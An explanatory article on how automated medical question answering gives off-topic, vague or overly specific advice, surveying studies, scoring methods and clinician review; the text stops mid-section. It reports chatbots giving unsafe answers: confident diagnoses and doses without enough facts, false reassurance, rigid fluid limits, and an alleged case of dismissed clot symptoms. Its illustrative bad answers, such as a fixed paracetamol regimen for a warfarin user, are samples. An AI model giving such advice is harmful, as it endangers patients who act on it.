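# Safety risks of automated medical question answering: off-topic, vague and overly specific advice, and clinician review

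## What automated medical question answering is, and three ways an answer can be unsafe

Automated medical question answering is the use of computer programs to answer health questions that people ask in ordinary language. Patients ask about symptoms, test results and medicines, while clinicians ask about doses, drug interactions and the evidence for a treatment. Most current systems compose a new answer to each question. Some answers contain false statements, which are dangerous when they are about a medicine, but an answer can also lead to harm even if every statement in it is true. It may address a different question from the one the person asked, be too general for the person to know what to do, or specify a dose or diagnosis before anyone has the facts to determine it.

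### Who asks, and where the answers appear

The public mostly encounters automated medical answers in chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and in the summaries that search engines show above their lists of links. Software can also draft a reply when a patient writes to a doctor through a patient portal (the clinic's secure website), and a clinician then edits and sends the draft. Other tools, made for clinicians, answer questions using guidelines and journal articles.

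More than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT health questions, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). The figure was 230 million in January 2026, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* studied a year of ChatGPT conversations from volunteers in the United States and found that health was the main subject of 10.2% of them, the largest share of any of its 28 subjects. That share rose to about one in eight around five and six in the morning, when most clinics are closed.

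*From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) describes a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults from June 2026. Of these adults, 34% used chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons. A quarter used them to work out what was causing symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to go to a doctor. Those two uses carry the most risk because the answer may determine whether anyone examines the patient. Yet OpenAI executives told reporters that they do not intend ChatGPT for diagnosis or treatment, according to Fierce Healthcare.

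### From copied passages to newly written answers

Older systems mostly used extractive question answering, in which a program finds a passage in a source document and copies it out as the answer. *Question answering systems for health professionals at the point of care*, a 2024 systematic review by Kell, Roberts and colleagues, examined 79 studies of these and related systems. The review presents one Covid-19 system as typical. That system first turned the question and every stored document into lists of weighted word counts, then picked the documents whose lists were most similar to the question's. A neural network marked the passages in those documents most likely to contain an answer, and the system ranked these passages by comparing them with the question.

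The results were often of little use in patient care. Many systems returned only a word or phrase, such as the name of a disease, with no guidance about what to do. Only five of the 79 studies used questions that clinicians had asked during consultations, and Kell and colleagues judged 85% of the systems to be at high risk of bias, mainly because of the questions their developers had used. According to their abstract, no system communicated how confident it was in its answers, although they scored one system as communicating uncertainties. Nearly all the systems computed a numerical score to choose between candidate answers but didn't show it to the reader.

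Abstractive question answering, in which a program writes its answer in new sentences, seemed likely to fix much of this. A doctor may want to know how to treat an infection in a patient with kidney disease who takes two other drugs, and no single passage is likely to cover that patient. A program that writes can combine several sources, fit the answer to the case and put it in plain words. It can also save time, which matters because health professionals find answers to only about half of their questions, as Kell and colleagues point out. The program is a language model, which is trained on large amounts of text and writes an answer piece by piece, choosing each piece based on what came before. The review's searches ended in February 2023, just before this change. Nine of its studies already used large language models, but only for supporting jobs such as finding and reordering passages.

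When the field moved from copying passages to writing new sentences, it gave up the ability to trace an answer to its source. A doctor who doubts a copied passage can open the original document and see who wrote it, when, and about which patients. This never guaranteed quality, since only two of the 79 studies ranked articles by strength of evidence, and the rest gave a letter to the editor the same standing as a major guideline. But a newly written sentence has no original to check, and a language model can write a fluent one that no source supports.

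Retrieval-augmented generation restores part of the link between an answer and its sources. The system first searches for documents, and a language model then writes an answer from them, usually with citations. The reader can open the cited guideline, but the answer is newly written text, so somebody still has to check it against the guideline. Even a faithful summary of a sound guideline doesn't help if the guideline covers a different problem from the patient's.

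### One question and several answers

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot, "I take warfarin. Can I take ibuprofen for my sore knee?" Warfarin slows blood clotting. Ibuprofen also interferes with clotting and irritates the stomach lining, so taking the two together raises the risk of a serious bleed.

A good answer might be: "Don't take ibuprofen unless your warfarin clinic has agreed to it, because taking both can cause serious bleeding. Paracetamol (acetaminophen) is usually safer. Take the lowest dose that helps, stay within the limit on the packet, and tell the clinic if you need it for more than a few days, since regular use can strengthen warfarin's effect. If you fell or knocked the knee, or if it is swollen or hot, have someone look at it today, because it could be bleeding inside the joint. Black stools, vomiting blood or a blow to the head need emergency care."

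Now suppose the chatbot instead writes, "A sore knee often settles with rest, ice and keeping the leg raised. After a few days, gentle exercises for the thigh muscles can help prevent it coming back." This answer is off-topic, meaning that it answers a question other than the one asked or dwells on a minor detail of it. A paragraph on warfarin and leafy vegetables would also be off-topic. The advice is reasonable, but the woman has a packet of ibuprofen in her hand and has just described her plan to what looks like a knowledgeable adviser. She may well take the lack of an objection as permission.

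A vague answer is too general for the reader to tell what applies to the case or what to do next. Here it might be, "Some painkillers can interact with blood thinners. Everyone is different, so use medicines with care and speak to a healthcare professional if you have concerns." Nothing in this answer is false either, and it contains the relevant fact, but the woman can't tell from it whether ibuprofen is one of those painkillers or whether the matter can wait until Monday.

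An overly specific answer has the opposite fault. It looks more helpful, but it commits to a diagnosis, dose, number or plan that the known facts do not support. For example, the program might write: "This is a flare of osteoarthritis. Take 1,000 mg of paracetamol four times a day for two weeks." This is the usual daily maximum for an adult, so it would look familiar to anyone who checked it. But the woman has not mentioned her weight, her liver or how much she drinks, any of which could call for less, and two weeks at the maximum can push the effect of warfarin too high. Nobody has examined her knee either. Even if she does have osteoarthritis, the answer is overly specific because the program had no grounds for the diagnosis when it wrote it, and the next person with the same question may have fallen and be bleeding into the joint.

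A pharmacist could recognize the factual error in "Ibuprofen is safe to take with warfarin" without knowing who had asked or why. To detect off-topic, vague or overly specific advice, a reviewer has to compare the whole answer with the question and with what the patient has and hasn't disclosed, because checking each sentence separately doesn't reveal these faults. A system can therefore do well on tests of medical knowledge and still give such answers, partly because of how developers train language models.

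These categories can overlap. All the bad answers above also leave out the warning about bleeding. This is an omission, the absence of something the reader needed to know to act safely. An off-topic answer can also be overly specific about the wrong subject. Whether an answer is suitably precise or overly specific depends on the facts available. Since July 2026, ChatGPT users in the United States have been able to connect their medical records, which could supply the weight and liver tests that the woman left out. But records can be out of date. OpenAI warns that a medicine may stay on the list after the person has stopped taking it. A dose that fits the record may then be wrong for the patient.

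### How such answers do harm

The most likely harm from the off-topic answer is that the woman treats herself wrongly by taking the ibuprofen. The vague answer could lead her to do the same, or to spend a night in avoidable pain. The confident diagnosis of osteoarthritis falsely reassures her and delays her care if the knee is filling with blood. An answer that treated every ache on warfarin as a probable haemorrhage would also be harmful. It might send her to an emergency department unnecessarily or, worse, frighten her into stopping the warfarin, which she takes to prevent a clot that could cause a stroke.

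SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches Health in ChatGPT a day after lawsuit seeks to block* (2026) describes a July 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI by Scott Winters, a former pastor in Florida, over advice from an older model, ChatGPT-4o. According to the complaint, the chatbot dismissed Winters's dizziness and swings in blood pressure as "not something dangerous" and said that eight to ten more episodes would justify serious concern. When he mentioned tenderness in the groin, a possible sign of a clot in a deep vein, it allegedly replied with religious encouragement. If the complaint is accurate, the first answer was overly specific and the second was off-topic. The complaint says Winters delayed treatment for roughly six weeks and then nearly died of a pulmonary embolism, a clot that blocks blood flow in the lungs. Asked about the suit, an OpenAI executive said it is an oversimplification to treat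 chatbots as the only influence on people's medical decisions.

Some people use an AI answer in place of a medical visit. Gallup found that 14% of Americans who had recently used AI for health information, or about 14 million adults, had skipped a visit to a provider in the past 30 days because of what they read. Each skipped visit is an opportunity for harm, but some of the visits were surely unnecessary, so the figure is a poor guide to how much harm occurred. In polling by KFF, a health policy research organisation, 58% of adults who had used AI for physical health advice in the past year later followed up with a doctor or other provider. For many of the others, the chatbot's answer was probably the only professional-sounding advice they got.

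### Grading harm

Researchers usually grade the severity of harm on a five-level scale, similar to those hospitals use when they report patient-safety incidents. The exact wording of the levels varies between studies.

| Grade | Usual meaning | What it could mean for the woman on warfarin |
|---|---|---|
| None | No effect on health | She takes nothing and asks a pharmacist on Monday |
| Mild | Brief symptoms, little or no treatment | A sore stomach that settles when she stops the ibuprofen |
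| Moderate | Injury that needs treatment but leaves no lasting damage | A slow stomach bleed that a doctor finds and treats in time |
| Severe | Life-threatening or lasting injury | A bleed in the brain that leaves her disabled |
| Death | Death | A fatal bleed |

Safety ratings should record how likely harm is as well as how severe it could be. Most people who take a couple of ibuprofen tablets with warfarin will not have a brain haemorrhage, and a rater who records only the worst possible outcome will make almost any advice about medicines look deadly. *Large language models encode clinical knowledge* (Singhal, Azizi and colleagues, 2023), an early and influential evaluation at Google, measured the two separately. It used 140 health questions from the public, answered by clinicians and by two language models. Nine other clinicians, who did not know where each answer came from, rated the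 extent of possible harm, its likelihood, incorrect content and omissions. Lay people judged whether the answers were helpful and addressed what the person asking wanted to know.

The panel judged that 29.7% of the answers from the general model, Flan-PaLM, could lead to harm, against 5.9% for Med-PaLM, a version adapted to medicine, and 5.7% for the clinicians. The models are long out of date, but the clinicians' figure is still a useful reminder that qualified people also give answers that are judged potentially harmful. Only one clinician rated each answer, and the ratings were predictions, since no patient had followed the advice. The rating scheme covered relevance and missing content but had no separate category for answers that went further than the facts allowed.

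### What counts as clinician review

Clinician review means that a qualified health professional checks an answer, and can change or stop it, before anyone acts on it. For example, a nurse might correct a draft reply before sending it, though clinicians do miss faults in drafts. A doctor's audit of a sample of chatbot conversations a month later can be useful, but it isn't clinician review because the patients have already acted.

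The definition also excludes two things that companies offer as safeguards. OpenAI worked with hundreds of physicians, who wrote test cases and scoring guides and tried out the health feature before its release. They checked the model's general performance, and none of them will see the answer about the sore knee. OpenAI also encourages users to verify important information and discuss medical decisions with their healthcare provider. The patient then has to arrange the review, and has little reason to do so after reading that the problem is minor.

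Reference tools for clinicians are harder to classify. A doctor who looks up a dose reads the answer before it affects the patient and can reject it, so the tool technically meets the definition. But the doctor asked because of a gap in their own knowledge, and may struggle to notice that the answer is too precise or applies to a slightly different group of patients. A clinician reading a draft reply to a patient more often knows the subject already.

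## Why generated answers drift, blur or claim too much, and how this is measured

Off-topic, vague and overly specific answers have several causes, some better supported than others. Experiments show that answers get worse when the question leaves out a fact the answer depends on or when the system retrieves the wrong document. The evidence that models give too much weight to a single word, or drop the conditions attached to a piece of advice, comes mostly from researchers reading faulty answers. The role of training is largely inferred.

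### A deciding fact is missing

People who write to a chatbot often don't know which facts a doctor would need. "What should I take for a headache?" is clear, but the right answer depends on whether the person is pregnant, has liver disease or takes a blood thinner. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) calls such questions underspecified. Unlike an ambiguous question, an underspecified one has a clear meaning and gives no sign that anything is missing. A language model can then write a confident answer that fits only one kind of patient, and the rest of the conversation builds on the unstated assumption that the user is that kind of patient.

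Retrieving more documents doesn't help, because guidelines don't record whether a particular patient is pregnant, so someone has to ask. Abbasian, Farahani and colleagues (2026), in *A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries*, tested how much asking helps. They took 1,034 computer-generated patient records, each with one of 32 diagnoses, and hid about half of each patient's symptoms. They then had five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, name the diagnosis. The models ranked the exact diagnosis first in only 0.6% to 11% of cases, whether they answered straight away or reworded the question first. When a separate program first asked about the hidden symptoms, the figure rose to between 58% and 71%.

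Without the hidden symptoms, the models still got the broad category of illness right 75% to 84% of the time, but almost every exact diagnosis was wrong. The artificial records probably affected the size of this gap. Viral sinusitis accounted for 29% of the cases, so a program that gave everyone that diagnosis would have been right more often than any model that didn't ask questions. The simulated patients also answered each question from a complete record, which real patients can't do.

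The models in that experiment had to give a diagnosis, so it doesn't show whether they would have noticed the gap themselves. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) tested this by deleting the second half of the user's last message in 50 health conversations. A safe reply would point out the missing text, ask about it or hedge. According to judge models from rival companies, the four models answered confidently, as if they had the whole message, in 8% (Claude Opus 4.8) to 33% (Gemini 3.5 Flash) of conversations. Two independent clinicians were mostly stricter than the judge models. In a sample of 50 answers, one judged 30% overconfident and the other 48%.

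The deletions were crude: many cut a word in half, and 14 of the 33 shortened conversations behind the clinicians' sample were still answerable or nearly so. But the clinicians' verdicts barely changed on the cases where Afrasyab judged that important clinical facts had been deleted. The models did not lack medical knowledge, since they answered 92% to 96% of licensing-exam questions correctly. When Afrasyab removed the patient description from those questions and added the option "There is not enough information to answer this question", the models still chose a medical answer 10% to 20% of the time.

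Users seem happy to answer questions before they get advice. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), 130 people compared a model that asks for context with the ordinary model it was based on. They preferred the one that asked, including for how well it tailored its answers to their situation.

### The retrieved case is not the patient's case

Retrieval-augmented systems can also go wrong by retrieving passages that don't fit the patient. Many of them, like older systems, choose passages by their numerical similarity to the question. Two passages about the same disease can score almost the same even if only one concerns a patient with kidney failure. The risk is greatest for people with rare diseases or several illnesses, since few documents describe anyone like them.

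Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Cases Get Rare*, tested GPT-5.2 on 639 questions drawn from published case reports, which describe unusual patients whom guidelines don't cover. They altered details such as the patient's age and added unrelated illnesses so that no question simply repeated its report, and physicians checked the results. GPT-5.2 answered 56% correctly from its training alone, 77% with the top-ranked report from a collection of 53,617, 82% with the top five, and 90% when given the right report.

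Because the model and the questions stayed the same, the difference between 77% and 90% is a fair estimate of how much imperfect search lowers performance when the system reads one report. The best of 15 search methods ranked the right report first only 64% of the time. The loss could be larger in practice, because this collection always contained the right report, and a doctor with a truly new kind of patient may find none.

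Giving a model more reports doesn't always make its answers more accurate. GPT-5.2 improved with each added report, but OpenBioLLM, a medical model, fell from 63% correct with one report to 48% with three. It may have confused the patients with one another, or the input may have been too long, since three reports of average length roughly fill the amount of text it can process at once.

Even when given the right report, models made errors that resemble the three failures. Lee and colleagues had another language model sort these errors by type and spot-checked its work. For four leading models, more than 40% of the errors came from doing a different task from the one in the question. One question concerned a man who was bleeding into his chest from a damaged artery. The reference answer was to arrange emergency angiography, an X-ray examination of the blood vessels. The model recommended angiography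 but also a procedure to block the vessel. Many doctors would accept that answer, so the error count doesn't measure dangerous advice. Another answer was too vague because it recommended "conversion surgery", a label for a treatment strategy, where the report named an operation to remove part of the small intestine.

### The model seizes on one word

*Evaluating Safety of Large Language Models for Patient-facing Medical Question Answering* (Diekmann, Fensore and colleagues, 2024) includes a question from a man seeking help because his brother had been "stuck with locked-in syndrome" in Martinique for three years. Locked-in syndrome leaves a person conscious but almost completely paralysed. The model, Medalpaca-13B, replied that three years is a long time to be stuck anywhere and suggested contacting the embassy or the tourism office.

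The obvious explanation is that "stuck" and "Martinique" influenced the answer more than the name of the disease did. This is an inference from a single answer, although researchers noticed similar slips in transcripts from a randomised trial with members of the public. Testing it properly would require changing only the suspect word and checking whether the answer changed. The word "stuck" seems to have come from a language model, which Diekmann and colleagues used to reword each question in five ways. What looks like the brother's original plea, printed in the same entry, doesn't contain the word.

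They also found that rewording could change the answers more generally. But the new versions sometimes changed the meaning slightly, despite instructions to keep all the information, so it is hard to separate the effect of the wording from the effect of asking a different question. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) checks that each retelling of a case preserves the facts, and still reports that clinical models are less accurate when the case is told in a patient's own voice. Wording therefore matters, but nobody has yet shown how often a single word is responsible.

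### Training rewards both caution and completeness

After a model has learned from large amounts of text, developers train it further on judgements about which answers are better. If those judgements reward caution, the model will tend to add broad warnings and advice to see a professional. If they also reward completeness, it will tend to supply a diagnosis, several treatments and a follow-up plan. A single answer can easily contain both a confidently stated plan and a closing disclaimer that doesn't retract any of it.

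In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) found that three small models with no special adaptation explained symptoms, results or possible diagnoses in 89% of their draft replies, compared with 34% of clinicians' replies. The models gave treatment plans in 82% of drafts, compared with 19% of clinicians' replies. The researchers suggest that general training for safety and helpfulness causes the excess, but they didn't test this.

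Further training can change the habit. After the same models trained on 144,000 real exchanges between patients and clinicians, only 23% of their drafts contained an assessment and 26% a treatment plan. This fits the explanation, but it doesn't show which part of the original training produced the surplus.

### Conditions fall away when a source is condensed

A guideline may recommend the standard dose of a drug "only if kidney function is normal". Leaving out that condition makes a summary shorter and easier to read, and every remaining word may still come from the guideline. But the summary now recommends the dose to people whose kidneys can't clear the drug, so it is overly specific even though it looks faithful.

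Lee and colleagues found this type of loss in all the models they tested. The report on one man with AIDS and a worsening brain infection recommended readmitting him to hospital, starting the drug pembrolizumab and repeating the brain scan. The model had the report but named only the drug.

*MedScore* (Huang, DeLucia and colleagues, 2025) provides a more direct example, from a language model breaking medical answers into short statements. According to one sentence, doctors may recommend a specialist if certain tests are rare or uncommon. The model turned this into "They may recommend that you see a specialist." The researchers checked three answers by hand and found that 17 of 75 statements had lost a condition or another qualification. The sample is tiny, and neither study tested this cause directly by varying how far the model had to condense its source.

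### Why counting shared words is not enough

The traditional way to score a written answer automatically is to compare it with a reference answer. Two common scores, BLEU and ROUGE, count the words and phrases the texts share. A newer one, BERTScore, uses a language model to estimate how similar they are in meaning. All three run from 0 to 1 and are less reliable for medical answers, where "take ibuprofen" and "don't take ibuprofen" are nearly identical as text.

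Diekmann and colleagues compared these scores with human judgement. Eight openly available models answered patients' questions from two public collections. A doctor and two medical students rated most of the answers for agreement with medical consensus, missing content, possible harm and other qualities. The correlation between the automated scores and the human ratings was never stronger than about 0.2, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. PMC-Llama 13B ranked among the best models on some automated scores but worst on several human ratings.

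The scores are unreliable partly because PMC-Llama's training data included one of the question collections, so the model sometimes reproduced the reference answer exactly and earned a perfect score. A human rater found something missing from one of these copies, so the reference itself was incomplete. The human ratings were also imperfect. All three raters agreed on only 64% of ratings for the answers they had in common. The models are old, but a better model wouldn't fix these problems with the scores.

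### Dartmouth's editing-load measure

Seegmiller and colleagues at Dartmouth College estimate how much of a draft a clinician would have to change. Their program splits the clinician's own reply into sentences. For each sentence, a small language model searches the draft for matching content that the clinician wouldn't need to rewrite. If there is no match, the sentence counts as something the clinician must add. Any unmatched content in the draft counts as material to delete. On 50 test examples, the model's decisions about whether there was a match agreed with those of human annotators 96% of the time.

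The counts give three scores:

- precision = matched / (matched + deleted)
- recall = matched / (matched + added)
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the draft that the clinician keeps, and recall is the share of the clinician's reply that the draft covers. F1 is their harmonic mean, a type of average that falls closer to the lower of the two.

Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* describes a 32-year-old woman who took a drug for acid reflux and wrote about constant nausea. The draft suggested that the medicine might call for a change in diet, whereas the doctor asked whether she could be pregnant. In a hypothetical count, the draft has ten sentences and the doctor's reply has four. Two match, perhaps an expression of sympathy and an invitation to call. The doctor deletes the other eight, about diet and reflux,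 and adds two, the pregnancy question and the offer of a test. Precision is 2/10, or 0.20, recall is 2/4, or 0.50, and F1 is about 0.29.

When a clinician has to delete much of a draft, its precision is low, which suggests that the draft drifted from the point or buried it in unnecessary detail. Low recall suggests that the draft is vague or leaves something out. A draft that says only "Sorry you feel unwell, please call us" could have perfect precision and very poor recall.

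Neither score measures harm, because both weight every sentence equally. The woman's draft would get the same scores if the doctor's two additions were a greeting and the clinic's opening hours. The eight deleted sentences might all be true and harmless. Conversely, a draft could match nine sentences out of ten and give ten times the right dose in the tenth.

### What the Dartmouth study found

The data came from 146,000 exchanges between 10,105 patients and their primary care clinicians at one rural American health system. The researchers used most of these exchanges for training and tested drafts on three smaller sets. For the first set, nurses wrote ideal replies to 300 real messages, with no time limit. The second contained 300 replies that clinicians had sent, and the third paired 100 partly artificial messages with replies written for the study.

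Three small models (Llama3-8B, Aloe-8B and Qwen3-8B) ran on all three sets. To protect patients' privacy, the three larger ones (Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-OSS) saw only the partly artificial messages. The researchers compared a plain instruction with four ways of adapting the models:

- a prompt that lists eight themes of good replies, such as empathy, questions about symptoms and backup plans;
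- retrieval of five similar past exchanges;
- fine-tuning, or further training, on the 144,000 exchanges;
- TADPOLE, which continues from the fine-tuned model and trains it to prefer better replies over deliberately worsened ones.

The table gives results for the partly artificial messages, the only set on which all the models can be compared. The figures for small models are averages of three.

| Source of the draft | Precision | Recall | F1 |
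|---|---|---|---|
| Small models, plain instruction | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Small models, theme prompt | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| Small models, retrieval | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| Small models, fine-tuning | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| Small models, TADPOLE | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, plain instruction | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, theme prompt | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| Another clinician | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.24 |

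On the real messages, the small models scored lower, with an F1 of about 0.10 before adaptation and no more than 0.15 after it. Fine-tuning made drafts more precise but lowered recall, because the models learned to leave out surplus material and also left out some of what the clinician wanted.

The last row of the table shows how much clinicians differ from one another. A doctor and two nurses each answered the same 40 messages, and the researchers treated each person's replies as drafts for the others. The F1 was only 0.24, slightly below the best model's. This is weak evidence that Gemini drafts as well as a colleague, because the measure penalises any departure from one person's reply, including sensible ones. Gemini's drafts also covered more of the target reply than a colleague's did, but a larger share of their content would need to be deleted.

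Seegmiller and colleagues interpret an F1 of 0.26 as a 26% reduction in editing. This conversion is loose because it counts deleting a sentence as the same amount of work as writing one, and they did not time clinicians. Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author, guesses in Dartmouth's account that drafts will help substantially only once clinicians edit less than 30% of the content.

The study's best-known finding is that models rarely ask patients questions. The small models asked about symptoms in 2% of their unadapted drafts, while clinicians did so in 36% of replies. But the clinicians' figure averages three very different sets of replies. Only 5% of the replies they had actually sent to patients asked about symptoms. The share was 23% among the nurses with unlimited time and 79% for the partly artificial messages, and in both sets the clinicians filled in a form with a separate box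 for symptom questions. So the drafts asked about symptoms much less often than clinicians working carefully, but only slightly less often than busy clinicians. Part of the problem is also easy to correct, since the theme prompt alone raised the models' share from 2% to 26%. The models can ask about symptoms but usually don't unless prompted.

### Checking claims and sources

The Dartmouth measure needs a clinician's reply for comparison. Another approach splits an answer into separate claims and reports the share that a trusted source supports. FActScore, a widely used method of this kind, came from work on biographies, where a claim such as "Michael Collins was a pilot" can be checked without context. Medical claims often need their context, and a checker that drops "if your kidneys are healthy" may assess a different statement from the one in the answer.

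Huang and colleagues' method, MedScore, prompts the model that splits answers into claims to keep conditions attached to each claim, replace vague words such as "this" with what they refer to, and ignore sympathy and small talk. In the three hand-checked answers, 72% of MedScore's claims were valid, compared with 19% of FActScore's. A third method, VeriScore, reached 90%, but it extracted only ten claims, compared with MedScore's 39, and missed much of the content.

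The final score also depends on the source used to check the answer. Huang and colleagues tried a model's own knowledge, a doctor's original answer and a collection of medical texts, and the results varied considerably. An answer with a high score could still be off-topic, vague or overly specific. True advice about resting a sore knee would pass even if the question was about warfarin. MedScore also excludes statements about the individual patient, because textbooks can't confirm them, so an unfounded "you have osteoarthritis" might not be checked.

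*ASTRID* (Chowdhury, He and colleagues, 2025) introduces three scores for systems that retrieve documents before they answer. The researchers, who work at the company Ufonia, used questions that patients asked an automated voice agent after cataract surgery. Context relevance measures whether the system found passages relevant to the question. Refusal accuracy measures whether it declined to answer when it had no relevant information. Conversational faithfulness is the share of informative sentences that the passages support, excluding courtesies and questions to the patient.

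They chose not to measure answer relevance in the usual way, by the similarity between question and answer, because that would give the embassy reply some credit for repeating "stuck" and "three years" and can miss the significance of a bare "yes". Similarity also doesn't account for the setting. A question about stomach cramps and vomiting is probably outside the scope of a call about routine eye surgery, but it could be urgent after a bowel operation.

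To test whether the scores reflect safety, Chowdhury and colleagues used them, along with whether each question fell within the system's remit, to predict clinicians' ratings of 132 answers. The average F1 was about 0.84 for harm and 0.72 for helpfulness. The prediction programs almost never identified answers that clinicians called slightly inappropriate, a category on which the clinicians often disagreed. The test set held only about two dozen answers, and people rather than software assigned the three scores for this experiment. The results are promising for one narrow service, but they don't show that ASTRID would work for general medical questions.

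Most of these methods use a language model as the judge, which introduces its own errors. When GPT-5.5 was the only judge in Afrasyab's experiment, it rated 14% of its own answers overconfident, while judges from three other companies rated 30% of them overconfident. Using several judges helped, but the stricter clinician still rejected about a quarter of the 31 answers in the clinicians' sample that all four judges had approved.

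## Clinicians' ratings of written answers

An automated score can't establish whether following an answer would hurt somebody, so many researchers ask clinicians to read the answers. They put the same list of questions to one or more models and save the replies. Usually they remove the models' names, and occasionally they mix in answers from doctors. Clinicians then score each answer, most often for relevance (does it address the question?), completeness (does it contain what the reader needs?), correctness and possible harm.

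Raters see the question next to the answer, so they can notice off-topic, vague and overly specific advice. The scoring form determines whether the results show these faults. If the form has no place for advice that goes beyond the known facts, a rater can only record it as possible harm or leave it out.

### Exam marks, written answers and near misses

The Google evaluation by Singhal and colleagues is old, but it shows why clinicians' ratings are needed alongside exam scores. Flan-PaLM answered 67.6% of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam correctly, beating the previous record by more than 17 percentage points. When the same model wrote full answers to the public's questions, clinicians judged only 61.9% of them in line with scientific consensus and 29.7% potentially harmful. Med-PaLM, adapted from Flan-PaLM with only a few example answers, reached 92.6% for consensus,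 close to the 92.9% for answers written by clinicians. Its 5.9% for potential harm was also close to the clinicians' rate. So few examples can't have added much medical knowledge, so they probably changed how the model used what it had already learned.

The test of relevance was weaker, since a single lay person judged each answer. A lay reader can spot an answer about the wrong disease, but will find it much harder to see that an answer about the right disease applies to a different kind of patient. Med-PaLM's answers were rated more relevant than Flan-PaLM's but less relevant than the clinicians'.

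*Answering real-world clinical questions using large language model based systems* (Low, Jackson and colleagues, 2024) reports how nine physicians judged five systems' answers to 50 questions, with irrelevant answers counted separately. The questions compared treatments, for example whether men over 50 with Crohn's disease spend less time in hospital on one drug than on another. Three of the systems were general chatbots (ChatGPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro). The others were OpenEvidence, which retrieves medical literature, and ChatRWD, which runs a new analysis of patient records for each question. An answer counted as irrelevant if fewer than five physicians called it even partly relevant. The share of irrelevant answers was 0% for OpenEvidence, 2% for Claude, 4% each for ChatGPT and Gemini, and 6% for ChatRWD.

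Few answers were therefore completely off topic, but many narrowly missed the question. For 72% of OpenEvidence's answers, neither "relevant" nor "not relevant" won a majority of the clinicians' ratings. The general chatbots sometimes cited studies of a related disease, such as ulcerative colitis when the question was about Crohn's. ChatRWD made major or minor errors in setting up the study in 45% of its answers. One analysis counted antibiotics as migraine drugs, and another included arm operations when it was meant to cover leg operations. A busy doctor could easily miss such an off-topic answer, because its wording matches the question even though its numbers come from the wrong patients.

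The physicians knew which system had written each answer. Many of the authors worked for Atropos Health, which makes ChatRWD, and the team chose only questions that ChatRWD could in principle handle. Its lead on other measures therefore deserves some scepticism. The findings that it gave irrelevant answers are more believable, because the company had no reason to exaggerate them. The team also excluded questions about dosage and length of treatment, where overly specific advice would do the most damage.

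### Dangerous answers with hardly a false statement

Answers to medical questions can be factually accurate and still unsafe. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (Ahmadi, Masnadi Khiabani et al., 2026) describes a small open model, Qwen3-14B, trained to satisfy checklists of what a good answer should contain. One practising clinician reviewed 56 of the model's answers and flagged only one incorrect fact, but judged that eight answers (14.3%) could have serious or life-threatening consequences if someone acted on them without further medical advice.

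The most common fault was failing to ask for clinical context, which occurred in nine answers. Five answers had overly broad disclaimers, five missed an emergency referral and four gave false reassurance. On scales from 1 to 5, the model scored highest for communicating with patients (4.05) and lowest for awareness of context (2.64). Its answers were pleasant to read and nearly always true, but they took little account of missing information about the patient.

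The abstract is much more reassuring, reporting that fewer than 2% of answers were unsafe. That figure is low because the clinician put only one answer in the category "unsafe", while rating eight as seriously harmful on a separate scale. The same person read the same answers, so the difference comes entirely from the rating form. The sample is also small, so the true rate of seriously harmful answers could plausibly be anywhere between 7% and 26%.

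Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran a more careful audit in *Safety, accuracy, empathy and information quality of six large language models*. In June and July 2026, they put 42 questions about diabetic kidney disease to the public websites of ChatGPT (GPT-5.5), Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V4, Doubao, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3.6. Five specialists rated all 252 answers without knowing which chatbot had written each one. The specialists had trained together and practised on 30 other answers, and they used a list of what each answer had to include, based on current guidelines.

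At least three of the five specialists judged 30 answers (11.9%) potentially unsafe. The number ranged from three out of 42 for ChatGPT to seven for Doubao, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Two kidney doctors then sorted the 30 answers by their main fault:

| Main fault | Answers |
|---|---|
| Incomplete advice about a medicine's purpose, monitoring or side effects | 9 |
| Fluid advice not fitted to the patient | 6 |
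| Rigid numbers or diets | 4 |
| False reassurance, or misreading of laboratory changes | 4 |
| Unsupported claims about causes or outlook | 4 |
| Wrong criteria for diagnosis or referral | 3 |

Overly specific advice makes up roughly half of the list, if that category includes the fluid advice, the rigid numbers and the unsupported claims. For example, Doubao set daily fluid limits by stage of disease, some as low as 600 to 800 millilitres. A safe limit depends on how much urine the person passes, whether they have swelling or heart failure, and whether they are on dialysis, and the chatbot had none of this information. Someone who followed the advice could become dangerously dehydrated. DeepSeek called an early fall in kidney function after starting a protective drug a "good sign" and gave a fixed range for it. A small fall can be harmless, but a patient whose kidneys are failing might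 read this and delay seeking help.

Gemini's answers received the highest ratings for empathy, but six of them were potentially unsafe. DeepSeek's received the lowest, and four of them were potentially unsafe. These numbers are too small to show that more empathetic answers tend to be less safe, but patients can't rely on a kind tone as a sign of safe advice. The doctors graded none of the 30 answers above moderate severity, which is somewhat reassuring. Nobody knows how human specialists would have scored on the same questions.

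### What a harm rate counts

In *A cross-sectional evaluation of Large Language Model answers to dental questions* (Mysior, Mysior and colleagues, 2026), two dentists labeled 2,700 answers from six models to 30 questions, asked in Polish and English. They classified 56% of outputs from GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B as harmful.

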